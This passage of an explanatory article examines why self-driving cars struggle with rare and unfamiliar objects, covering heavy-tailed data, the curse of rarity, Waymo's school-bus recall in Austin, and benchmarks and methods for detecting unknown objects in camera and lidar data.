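Engineers can get some idea of which case they are in from the share of observed kinds that occur exactly once. In this model, the number of distinct kinds seen grows as n^(1/a), and the share that occur once approaches 1/a in a large sample. If the 500 kinds that occur once are among 1,000 observed kinds, a is about 2. If they are among only 625, a is about 1.25. The two datasets have the same unseen share today, but another million objects would reduce it more for the first dataset than for the second. The model is only an approximation, and engineers cannot tell from this ratio whether the tail keeps the same shape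 among kinds too rare to have appeared.

By the same formula, a fleet that has driven five times as far is less likely to meet something new at any given moment, but it has met more new things in total, about 2.2 times as many at a = 2 and 3.6 times as many at a = 1.25. A growing fleet can therefore have more incidents even as each car becomes safer. For this reason, Koopman expects problems with edge cases to increase as robotaxi companies add cars and cities.

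### A ceiling, or a curse?

Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warned that a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises could prevent companies from making self-driving cars acceptably safe through a process of driving, failing and fixing. In this process, engineers wait for a surprise, repair the fault it exposes and send the car out again. Koopman concluded that the car must also detect surprises and stay safe despite them.

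The argument depends on the tail being heavy and on each repair dealing with little more than the surprise that prompted it. If training on one mobile crane also helped the detector recognise forklifts and diggers, the effective number of kinds would be much smaller. Koopman allows for some of this in his summary, where he recommends generalising from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations. "Ceiling" is also slightly too strong a word for the result. In a world that stays the same, the unseen share keeps falling, however small a is, until money and time run out. The share has a true floor if new kinds keep arriving, as electric scooters did. In his later essay, Koopman notes that the world is always changing and doubts that companies will solve the problem by training in the foreseeable future.

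Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), attribute the trouble to the rarity of safety-critical events in a world with a huge number of variables. They reject the emphasis on the tail, calling the shape of the distribution "not essential". Their argument is about training, where each step uses a small batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to shift the parameters. If one example in a million is critical and a batch holds 100 examples, only about one batch in 10,000 will contain a critical example, and ordinary examples alone will determine the direction in the rest.

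Liu and Feng compare two estimates of the gradient, one that uses every example and one that sets the contribution of ordinary examples to zero. They prove that

variance with all examples ≥ 10^r × variance with critical examples only

where r, the rarity, is −log₁₀ of the probability of a critical event. For events with a probability of one in a million, r is 6, and the estimate from all the data is at least a million times as noisy. They describe this growth as exponential in the rarity, which sounds worse than it is, because r is itself a logarithm. The factor 10^r is just 1 divided by the probability, so it doubles when the events become half as common.

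The theorem assumes that the gradients from ordinary examples cancel out on average, so that only the critical ones contribute to learning. It also assumes that the squared gradients are on average as large for ordinary examples as for critical ones. Liu and Feng suggest that the second assumption holds approximately at the start of training, when the parameters are random. But at that point a detector still has to learn to recognise ordinary cars and pedestrians, so their gradients do not cancel out. Once it has learned the common cases, their gradients may roughly cancel, but they will also be small, which breaks the second assumption. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold strictly. The assumptions fit their own example better than they fit perception. They trained simulated traffic to make dangerous manoeuvres to test self-driving cars, and the model learned almost nothing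 from moments without danger.

They also claim that imbalances in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one. For the million-to-one figure, they cite a study of how many test miles it takes to demonstrate reliability, which concerns crashes and not counts of labelled objects. *nuScenes* has about 414 adult pedestrian boxes for each wheelchair box, which is within the range they consider manageable. But rebalancing cannot work when there are no examples to give extra weight to.

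As a system improves, its failures become rarer, so engineers have less to learn from. This problem is worse for errors that persist across frames. A wrong label in a single frame may not matter, but the same mistake in frame after frame can cause a crash, and such repeated mistakes are much less common in the data.

The two arguments about the tail conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different questions. Liu and Feng ask how hard it is to learn from an event of a given rarity, which depends little on the rest of the distribution. The other argument concerns the shape of the tail, which determines how many such events remain unseen and how much another year of recording will help.

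### Mining, generating and scaling

A company with thousands of cars doesn't have to label everything they record. Laura Major, the head of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1 per cent of the driving data its fleet collects is useful. According to Tech Brew, the company therefore built Omnitag, a program that uses machine learning to search video, audio and lidar recordings for the useful part. Tesla has proposed a different filter, called shadow mode. As Liu and Feng describe it, the system compares the driver's behaviour with what the software would have done and flags moments when they differ, though Tesla has given no details in the literature.

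If only one recording in 100 is worth labelling, a perfect filter of this kind lets the same annotators cover 100 times as much driving. At a = 1.25, that would remove about 60 per cent of the unseen share, but the fleet still has to encounter an object before anyone can find it in the recordings. In shadow mode, if the software mistakes a person on the pavement for a post but neither it nor the driver would have braked, their decisions match and the error goes unnoticed.

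Generated data can supply examples that no fleet has recorded. Developers increasingly produce it with world models, which are trained on large amounts of video to simulate how a scene looks and develops. *The Waymo World Model* (2026), a company announcement, describes a system built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that generates matching camera and lidar data, including scenes of a tornado and of an elephant on the road. Nvidia's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) used generated driving videos as extra training data and reports improvements in lane detection, object detection and learned driving. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia announced Alpamayo, which Tech Brew describes as a suite of models, simulation tools and datasets for self-driving cars.

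World models should help most with rare combinations of common things. A developer who has recorded both construction workers and stop signs can generate thousands of scenes of workers holding signs, at night and in rain, and the request supplies the correct label. Unknown objects are harder, because someone has to think to request them. Ed Olson, the head of the self-driving company May Mobility, gives the example of a person carrying a disco ball down the street. A generator could surely produce that scene, but few engineers would have thought to request it. The generator has also learned from recorded data, so it may render unfamiliar things wrongly, and a detector trained on its images may learn quirks that real images lack. Developers can check for this by training two detectors, one with the generated scenes and one without, and comparing their detection rates on real examples of the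 same rare event. They therefore still have to collect some real examples, even if they don't use them for training.

Olson thinks that collecting cases is the wrong strategy. In Tech Brew he compares it to Pokémon, in which players try to catch every creature, and says that it "doesn't work very well" because new situations keep turning up. He believes that a system that could reason about how people behave would need much less data, like a 16-year-old who has had six hours of lessons. Liu and Feng also make a comparison with human learners, who typically need less than 100 hours of training. For perception, such comparisons understate the teenager's experience, which includes 16 years of looking at the world. Olson says that general-purpose vision algorithms already "do a pretty good job" with strange objects such as the disco ball, but that situations involving human behaviour are harder.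 He has a commercial interest in the reasoning approach, and the article gives no detection rates for either kind of case.

Larger models trained on more data might still improve across the board. Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained models of different sizes on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how road users will move and to plan the car's own path. The loss fell as a power of the computing used for training, and performance in simulated driving improved too. This is good evidence that scale helps on average. But rare events barely affect an average loss, so the curve could look the same even if the largest model had become no better at recognising them.

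In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) examined 34 models, mainly ones that match images with text, and counted how often the concepts in standard tests appeared in five of the datasets used to train such models. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of its frequency, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 improved accuracy about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The pattern remained after the team controlled for training images that closely resembled the test images. If driving models behave the same way, a company that multiplies all its data by ten will raise its accuracy on wheelchairs by a fixed amount, and that accuracy will remain well below its accuracy on cars.

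Later work extended the finding to combinations. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how often pairs of concepts appeared together in the training data relative to chance. Accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower for the most unusual pairings than for the most typical ones, even though the individual concepts were common. The unusual pairings resemble Koopman's worker with the stop sign, although the study tested general image models, not driving systems. Both studies also compare concepts within existing datasets. They suggest that targeted data on a rare combination would help more than another million ordinary scenes, but they don't show how much of that data a car would need.

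### The school buses of Austin

Waymo's handling of school buses has been a public test of targeted data for a familiar object. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus, passed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left around it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on all 519 of its buses, and Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that they filmed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

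Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A release widely deployed in mid-September changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. As a result, when a Waymo car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. Waymo identified this behaviour in October, corrected the software in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

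The filing attributes 12 citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of the 19 incidents in Austin are not among them. Some may date from before the new release was in wide use, and others may have had a different cause. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all, which does not fit the filing's account very well.

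On 20 November, the district's lawyer wrote that five more violations had occurred since Waymo reported on 5 November that the updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not have received the updates yet. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during school travel hours, and the company refused.

In early December, the district tried to help by giving Waymo a chance to collect data. Hafezizadeh offered the company a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session, which it told The Independent was meant to capture "various light patterns and conditions" (*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*). Hafezizadeh said "another two or three violations" followed. In one, on 19 December, a car slowed but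 did not fully stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. By early March 2026, the district had issued 25 tickets since August, and its assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "The Waymos were not learning". Koopman cites Marshall's 29 March Wired article on the attempt as evidence that retraining on an edge case can fail.

The public record supports a weaker conclusion. The recordings cover only four hours in a parking lot, with no moving traffic and no children crossing. Waymo has not said whether or when it trained a model on them and installed that model in its cars, so the violations in December and January may have involved software that was not trained on the recordings. The rate of violations did fall around the time of the November update, from 19 in the 12 weeks up to 14 November (about three every two weeks) to six in the following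 16 weeks (about one every three weeks), according to the district's records. School holidays account for part of that drop, and the number of Waymo cars on the road may also have changed. But the figures are consistent with an update that corrected one fault and left others.

The documented immediate cause of one later incident was a remote assistant's wrong answer, not the car's software, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, in clear weather and daylight, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed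 the same bus. They probably had human drivers, in which case a system that learned from ordinary traffic on that street would have learned the wrong behaviour. The board has not yet determined a probable cause for this incident or the others.

By November 2026, the regulator was no longer satisfied with the recall and had opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when the company declared the correction complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The regulator's statement is hard to reconcile with the count in Austin, where 19 of the 25 tickets date from mid-November or earlier. The regulator's total must include many incidents from elsewhere or incidents that led to no ticket, or else leave out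 some of the early ones.

Rarity is a poor explanation for these failures. Waymo told CBS News, in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. According to the recall filing, the cars had already stopped for the bus, but a change to one learned prediction had upset a decision elsewhere in the system. If this is correct, more pictures of buses would not have prevented the failures described in the filing. Data on light patterns could address a different weakness, in recognising whether a bus's signals are active, and the car's question on 12 January suggests that it had not fully determined this. Koopman speculates that end-to-end training is to blame, because once a network has learned an unwanted behaviour, it is hard to work out which new examples will remove it. He adds that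 this explanation is still unsettled, and the filing does not describe how the prediction component was trained.

Waymo also says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and none of the incidents in Austin involved a collision. Human drivers in the city still illegally pass stopped school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, but they far outnumber Waymo's cars, so the comparison requires a rate per encounter. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus and how they detect and classify one. The first answer would make it possible to estimate how often the cars fail, and the second could help show how many failures began with perception.

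## What does a detector do with an object it was never trained on?

A self-driving car's developers have taught it to recognise school buses, but probably not a mattress that has fallen off a lorry. If a mattress is lying in the lane ahead, the detector can do one of three things with it.

The detector can force the mattress into a known class and return a box labelled "car" or "barrier". The car may still brake, but the prediction module will forecast the mattress's movement as if it were a car or barrier. The detector can also treat the mattress as background and return no box, which leaves the planner with no object to brake for. If the developers have provided for it, the detector can instead flag the mattress as an unknown object, and the car can slow down or steer around it.

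Ordinary training pushes a detector to ignore any object without a box in the dataset, because such objects count as background. These include the strollers and wheelchairs in the "void" category of the *nuScenes* benchmark. Unless developers exclude those parts of the image from the loss, a detector that draws a box around a stroller gets a higher loss than one that ignores it.

Much of the research on unknown objects uses semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel of an image or every point of a lidar cloud. The Cityscapes benchmark has 19 classes, including road, sky and vegetation. Unless a model trained on them can reject all 19, it has to assign one to every pixel of the mattress, and it may label half of the mattress "car" and the other half "road".

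### What softmax discards

Softmax makes a low confidence score an unreliable way to spot an unknown object. Suppose a model gives a patch of the mattress raw scores of 2 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 4 for road. The exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 54.6, which add up to 64.7, so softmax gives road a probability of 54.6/64.7, or about 84 per cent.

Now suppose the raw scores are −8, −9 and −6. Each is 10 lower than before, so every class fits the patch much worse. But lowering all the scores by 10 divides each exponential by the same factor, e¹⁰ or about 22,000, and the factor cancels:

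exp(zₖ − 10) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − 10) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Road gets 84 per cent again, even though no class fitted well, because the confidence score depends only on the differences between the class scores.

Other formulas work on the raw scores and keep this information. Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOSS*, give the common ones, each written so that a higher value means the object is more likely to be unknown:

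| Anomaly score | Formula | Raw scores 2, 1, 4 | Raw scores −8, −9, −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 1 − max pₖ | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Entropy | −Σ pₖ log pₖ | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Maximum raw score (MaxLogit) | −max zₖ | −4 | 6 |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(zₖ) | −4.17 | 5.83 |

Entropy measures how evenly the softmax shares are spread, so, like the maximum share, it stays the same when all the raw scores fall by 10, whereas MaxLogit and energy both rise by 10. MaxLogit and energy usually give similar values because the largest exponential makes up most of the sum in the energy formula.

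However, training does not fix the overall level of the network's raw scores. Cross-entropy is computed from the softmax shares, so adding 10 to every raw score leaves the loss unchanged. MaxLogit and energy therefore work only if unfamiliar objects produce weak scores for every class. This is plausible, since a network learns to respond strongly to wheels, legs and lane markings, and a mattress has none of them, but it is an empirical claim that can be false.

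### Open-set recognition and open-space risk

Walter Scheirer and colleagues introduced the standard formulation of this problem, open-set recognition, in 2013. In open-set recognition, a model must identify objects that belong to a known class and reject the rest as unknown. Most vision models of the time relied on the closed-set assumption that every object they would process belonged to one of the training classes.

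Scheirer and colleagues also defined a quantity for what goes wrong, the open-space risk. Think of every possible input as a point in a space of features, such as height, width and colour. Open space is the part of it that lies far from all training examples. For a recogniser f, where f(x) is 1 if it assigns the class to input x and 0 if it doesn't, the risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

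where O is the open space and S is a large region containing both O and the training examples. The risk is the share of the class's territory for which there is no evidence.

For example, suppose a model recognises trucks by height alone. The trucks in its training data are 3 to 4 metres tall, everything else is shorter, and S extends up to 20 metres. The rule "anything above 3 metres is a truck" classifies all the training data correctly. It covers a range of 17 metres, 16 of which lie above the tallest truck, so its open-space risk is 94 per cent. The rule "anything between 3 and 4.5 metres is a truck" is equally accurate on the training data, but its risk is only 33 per cent.

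A standard classifier tends to learn the first kind of rule, because its loss depends only on separating the known classes from each other. If its raw score for "truck" increases steadily with height, a 10-metre crane gets a higher truck score than any real truck. MaxLogit and energy would then make the crane look especially familiar.

Scheirer and colleagues proposed minimising open-space risk and error on the training data together. These goals conflict because a model that accepts only near-copies of its training examples has close to zero open-space risk but rejects most new trucks. Real images also have many features, and what counts as far from the training data depends on which ones the network has learned.

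### Can a program learn what it has not seen?

Examples of unknown objects would help to draw this boundary, but once developers have collected them, the objects are no longer unknown. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) builds on results published with colleagues in 2022 to study when a program can learn to reject unfamiliar inputs. An input is "out-of-distribution" if it comes from outside the distribution of the known classes. Roughly, the task is learnable if a program's error approaches the lowest its available rules allow as training examples accumulate, whatever the unknown inputs turn out to be. Fang derives a condition that every learnable case must meet and uses it to prove that the task is not learnable in several settings.

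Overlap between known and unknown objects is one obstacle. Imagine a street outside a mannequin warehouse, where most upright human shapes at the kerb are mannequins, and an ordinary street where they are all people. A detector trained on pedestrians has the same training data in both cases. The most accurate answer to a human shape is "unknown" on the first street and "pedestrian" on the second, so no program that learns only from this data can be right on both. (For safety, of course, braking for a mannequin is the better mistake.)

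Even if no unknown object looks exactly like a known one, the program has to estimate how far each class extends beyond its training examples. If engineers could guarantee that every unknown object differs from all known ones by some minimum amount in the network's features, the program could accept anything closer than that to a training example and reject everything else. With enough examples, it would rarely be wrong. But like the Hoeffding bound, this result depends on an assumption about the world that mathematics can't establish.

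The impossibility theorems don't rule out detecting unknown objects in every setting. Fang notes that some of their conditions may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in several practical scenarios. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires one number of training examples to be enough in every case. They also consider non-uniform learnability, which lets the number depend on the case, and several of the negative results then become positive. The relaxed definition is less useful to safety engineers than it sounds, because without knowing which case applies, they can't tell whether they have collected enough data.

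The theorems also apply only to learning from the known classes. They don't cover a system with another source of evidence, such as a lidar that measures a solid shape in the lane regardless of its class.

### How benchmarks score the detection of unknown objects

In anomaly segmentation, a model gives every pixel or lidar point an anomaly score, and the benchmark tests how well these scores separate unknown objects from everything else. Researchers mainly report two measures, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

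An image might have 20 anomalous pixels and 10,000 normal ones. Ranked from highest to lowest anomaly score, the pixels start with ten anomalous ones, followed by 100 normal ones, nine more anomalous ones, another 900 normal ones, the last anomalous one and the remaining 9,000 normal ones.

Each anomalous pixel has a precision, which is the share of pixels from the top of the ranking down to that one that are anomalous. The precision is 100 per cent for each of the first ten anomalous pixels, between 10 and 16 per cent for the next nine, and 2 per cent for the last. Average precision is the mean of these 20 values, which is 56 per cent.

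The false positive rate at 95 per cent detection is the share of normal pixels that a system wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous ones. Here, catching 19 of the 20 anomalous pixels means also flagging 100 of the 10,000 normal ones, a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Even at this low rate, 100 of the 119 flagged pixels are false alarms.

Anomalies are even rarer in real data. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested a method on 1,960 lidar scans from the Spotting the Unexpected (STU) dataset. Only 87,499 of the 193,879,969 points belonged to anomalies, about one in 2,200, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.05 per cent. The method had an average precision of 35.67 per cent and a false positive rate of 10.61 per cent. At that rate, it flagged 20.55 million normal points, or about 10,500 per scan, to find about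 42 anomalous points per scan.

### From Lost and Found to RoadAnomaly

Lost and Found, published in 2016, was an early dataset of small hazards on the road. Fishyscapes followed in 2019. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes the two public Fishyscapes validation sets, one with 100 real images from Lost and Found and the other with 30 Cityscapes scenes that have objects from other photographs pasted in. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has separate tracks for anomalies and obstacles. The anomaly track has 100 test images of varied, often conspicuous objects, and the obstacle track has 327 test images of small hazards, some at night or in bad weather.

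Pasted objects are easy to produce, so developers also use them for training. In this technique, called outlier exposure, they paste objects from a general image collection into street scenes and train the model to treat them as unknown. Yan and Elger collected figures for RbA ("rejected by all"), a method that flags anything the model doesn't assign to a known class. Outlier exposure raised its average precision by 16 points on Fishyscapes images with pasted objects and by 10 points on those with real ones. The smaller gain on real objects suggests that a model can learn to detect pasting as well as unfamiliar objects.

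The best methods also score very highly on RoadAnomaly (2019), a set of 60 photographs from the internet, half of which show animals. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) lists one method, OodDINO, with an average precision of 95.21 per cent and a false positive rate of 2.11 per cent. Results this good from a car on the road would come close to solving the problem of detecting unfamiliar objects.

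Sixty photographs are too few to show that. If a method finds the object in 57 of 60 independent images, the Hoeffding bound gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The bound applies to simple success rates, not to average precision, but having few independent images makes both estimates less certain. Researchers have also been comparing methods on the same 60 images for years, and the best score from many comparisons tends to overstate how well the method works. Even the published figures for a single method differ. Nayal and colleagues list an average precision of 90.28 per cent for RbA, while Yan and Elger give 85.42 with outlier exposure and 78.45 without it.

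A detector's result on one benchmark is also a poor guide to its result on another. Maskomaly, a method that reuses an existing segmentation network without further training, had an average precision of 94 per cent on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly images when Yan and Elger ran it, but 17 per cent on the real images in Fishyscapes. Part of its anomaly score comes from four of the network's 100 internal masks, chosen because they responded to anomalies the developers had looked at. The choice is therefore itself an induction from those examples. On ADE-OoD, a benchmark built from more varied photographs, RbA has the best average precision in Nayal and colleagues' table, at 66.82 per cent, but it flags 82 per cent of normal pixels in order to find 95 per cent of the anomalous ones.

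### DriveOSS: real objects in five conditions

Yan and colleagues built DriveOSS to test known and unknown objects together under more realistic conditions. Their car recorded 12,661 frames with a lidar and six cameras in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. The training scenes contain only known classes. The test scenes, recorded elsewhere, also contain real objects such as ladders, office chairs, shopping carts and rubbish bags. The team placed some of these objects on or beside the road, and others were already there. Annotators labelled an object as an outlier if it was outside the 19 known classes and on or right next to the drivable surface.

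The team trained six segmentation models on only the known classes of their own dataset and two others, and combined five of the models with each of five anomaly scores. The sixth, LIDO, learns the typical features of each known class and uses them to compute its own anomaly score. The first table gives the probability, in per cent, that a random outlier point gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal point, so 50 is no better than chance.

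| Model | Max. softmax | MaxLogit | Energy | Entropy | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3Former (lidar) | 26.35 | 34.60 | 37.94 | 26.63 | 89.80 |
| LCPS (lidar) | 78.76 | 46.06 | 46.92 | 79.76 | 50.65 |
| Mask4Former3D (lidar) | 79.43 | 76.44 | 70.77 | 78.38 | 67.91 |
| LCPS (lidar and camera) | 77.84 | 74.57 | 74.94 | 78.67 | 61.74 |
| Mask4Former3D (lidar and camera) | 70.38 | 60.37 | 47.27 | 66.85 | 45.43 |

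LIDO scores 91.70 on the same measure. The two formulas that keep the overall level of the raw scores, MaxLogit and energy, beat maximum softmax only for P3Former, where all three are worse than guessing. MaxLogit did help on older camera benchmarks. In Yan and Elger's figures, for example, it raised average precision on the real Fishyscapes images from 6 to 19 per cent. The level of the raw scores is therefore useful in some networks and misleading in others, as one would expect if training doesn't control it.

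The second table also shows how well each model recognises known classes, measured by intersection over union averaged over the 19 classes. For each class, this is the number of points that both the model and the annotators assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The last three columns give each model's best result with any of the anomaly scores, and the best score may differ between columns. All values are percentages.

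| Model | Known classes, ordinary scenes | Known classes, test scenes | False positive rate at 95% detection | Average precision | Known classes after flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3Former (lidar) | 43.27 | 29.58 | 45.94 | 3.53 | 8.36 |
| LCPS (lidar) | 51.94 | 33.75 | 46.95 | 1.38 | 20.75 |
| Mask4Former3D (lidar) | 34.98 | 31.11 | 97.63 | 12.57 | 9.58 |
| LIDO (lidar) | 58.35 | 40.99 | 32.66 | 4.44 | 22.98 |
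| LCPS (lidar and camera) | 54.05 | 34.00 | 54.44 | 1.75 | 17.41 |
| Mask4Former3D (lidar and camera) | 48.44 | 28.46 | 96.85 | 7.11 | 11.27 |

Even LIDO has to flag about a third of all normal points to find 95 per cent of the outlier points. Mask4Former3D with the RbA score has the highest average precision, 12.57 per cent, but its false positive rate at the same detection level is 100 per cent. It ranks some outlier points near the top and at least one in 20 at the very bottom, where the network has in effect treated them as part of a known class.

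For the last column, the team chose a threshold that found 95 per cent of outlier points in a separate set of validation scenes, then relabelled every test point above it as an outlier. With P3Former and maximum softmax, the score for "road" fell from 53.58 to 0.03 per cent, because nearly the whole road was relabelled as an outlier. LIDO did best again, but its score for the outlier class was only 1.07 per cent. If its threshold also finds 95 per cent of the outlier points in the test scenes, it raises roughly 90 false alarms for each outlier point it finds.

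The average precision scores of 95 per cent on RoadAnomaly and 4 per cent on DriveOSS are not directly comparable. RoadAnomaly scores pixels in photographs, often of large animals, while DriveOSS scores lidar points, and average precision drops when anomalies make up a smaller share of the data. The false positive rate does not depend directly on that share, and it is also much worse on DriveOSS (33 per cent) than on RoadAnomaly (2 per cent), although the sensors, models and training data differ too. STU is a closer comparison for DriveOSS because it also has lidar scans of real unknown objects, although only in clear daytime conditions. LIDO's false positive rate on STU is 34.85 per cent, nearly the same as on DriveOSS.

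These figures may exaggerate the danger in one respect. DriveOSS scores every point and tests one frame at a time, but a car can avoid a ladder without flagging 95 per cent of its points, and it has many frames in which to notice it. Scoring each object over the car's whole approach would measure safety better. False alarms would still be a problem, since a car can't drive if it treats a third of its surroundings as suspicious.

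DriveOSS also provides less evidence about bad weather than its five conditions suggest. About 77 per cent of the outlier points in the test set come from clear scenes, so the pooled results mostly reflect clear weather. Snow appears in two sequences with 352 frames.

Changes that improve a detector's recognition of known classes can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar objects. Adding a camera improved recognition of known classes in ordinary scenes, by 13 points for Mask4Former3D, but made that model worse at ranking outliers with all five anomaly scores. Zhang and colleagues limited this kind of damage on STU with ReinSeg, which adds camera information to LIDO's lidar features but caps the change at a tenth of each feature's size. Without the cap, the false positive rate rose from 10.61 to 77.77 per cent. In another variant, training also adjusted LIDO's own parameters, which improved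 recognition of known classes from 53 to 79 per cent but raised the false positive rate to 52 per cent.

The cameras also account for less of ReinSeg's success than the headline comparison suggests. Before adding images, the team adapted LIDO to STU's training scans, partly with artificial outliers. This alone cut the number of wrongly flagged points from 67.54 million to 24.94 million, and adding images cut it to 20.55 million. The adaptation therefore produced about nine-tenths of the reduction.

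### What image-text models add

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, gave researchers another way to broaden a detector's knowledge. It learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions collected from the internet. CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers, and training made the lists similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for others. To classify a picture, a program compares its list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a car" and picks the most similar phrase. Developers can add a class by typing its name, without collecting examples.

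*Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes this as a way of turning closed-set problems into open-set ones. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*. They argue that although CLIP's training data may have covered almost everything, its output is limited to the phrases it is given, so the closed set is now defined by that list instead of by the training data.

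One study tested six image-text classifiers on 50,000 photographs from 1,000 classes. Each classifier labelled every photograph twice, first with all the class names available and then with the correct name removed, so that every answer in the second round was wrong. The study then looked for a confidence threshold to separate the correct answers in the first round from the errors in the second. When the threshold was set to keep 95 per cent of the correct answers, only 46 to 58 per cent of the answers that passed it were correct, even using each model's best confidence measure. The study's counts imply that 53 to 69 per cent of the photographs in the second round still passed the threshold with a wrong name. Seven object detectors did worse on a separate set of everyday scenes, where at best one in five detections was correct at the equivalent threshold.

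The test is harsh in two ways. Its 1,000 classes include many breeds of dog, so some mistakes are mild, such as calling a husky a malamute after "husky" has been removed from the list. Half of the trials also involve an unknown object, a much larger share than on an ordinary street. But neither point makes it less serious when a model confidently calls a mattress a car.

Newer methods for driving use CLIP to check or name suspicious regions. Yan and Elger's method takes the area that a segmentation network labels as road and fills in its outline. Any gap inside the outline may be an obstacle, so the method cuts it out and compares it with 19 phrases for the known classes. If one phrase's softmax share exceeds 0.8, the method treats the gap as a familiar object, and otherwise as an anomaly. On the real Fishyscapes images, this raised average precision from Maskomaly's 17 per cent to 67 per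 cent. Adding general phrases such as "something unusual in a driving scene" raised it to 75 per cent, probably because an odd object could then match a phrase outside the known classes. The general phrases made almost no difference on the other benchmarks.

Both silent failures remain possible with this design. If the segmentation network labels the whole mattress as road, there is no gap for CLIP to examine. Because the comparison with the phrases uses softmax, a patch that resembles none of them can still pass the 0.8 threshold for "car".

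*Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (Reichard, Brasch and colleagues, 2025) goes further by naming unknown objects. Its method, Clipomaly, compares each part of the image with the names of the known classes and marks the regions where the match is most uncertain. It then searches a dictionary, or the output of a separate image-tagging model, for the word that best fits each region, and segments the image again with that word on the list. A planner could use these names to respond differently to an elephant and a plastic bag. With the tagging model, average precision on RoadAnomaly was 84.7 per cent, and on ordinary Cityscapes scenes the method lowered the recognition of known classes by only 0.2 points. But the tagging model may need too much computing power for a car, and with the lighter dictionary version average precision fell to 76.5 per cent.

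Text can also reduce false alarms on normal things that look odd, such as unusual clouds. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, trained a segmentation network to bring its features closer to CLIP's text embeddings for the known classes. Averaged over RoadAnomaly and the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, the false positive rate fell from 9.3 per cent with Mask2Anomaly, an earlier method without text, to 5.7 per cent. Average precision rose only from 87.2 to 88.4 per cent, and on RoadAnomaly it fell slightly. The network was also trained with outlier exposure, so these results don't show how well text works without stand-ins for unknown objects.

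Miller and colleagues found that adding names to the detector's list to cover missing objects led to more misclassifications of both known and unknown objects. Each extra name is another chance for a wrong match. If the list includes "mattress", "sofa", "rolled-up carpet" and "sandbag", the detector can mistake a distant car for any of them. Reichard and colleagues avoid this by adding a word only when a region of the current image seems to need it. Their method therefore depends on noticing the unknown region first, which they identify as its main weakness.

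A detector may correctly label an object in the lane as a "box" without giving the car a reliable way to tell whether it can safely drive over it. A planner has to treat an empty cardboard box differently from a concrete block of the same size and colour. *Is CLIP the main roadblock for fine-grained open-world perception?* (2024) finds that CLIP's internal representation separates colour, shape and material poorly, and the detectors built on it have similar limitations.

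## How do sensor noise, weather and light cause wrong labels?

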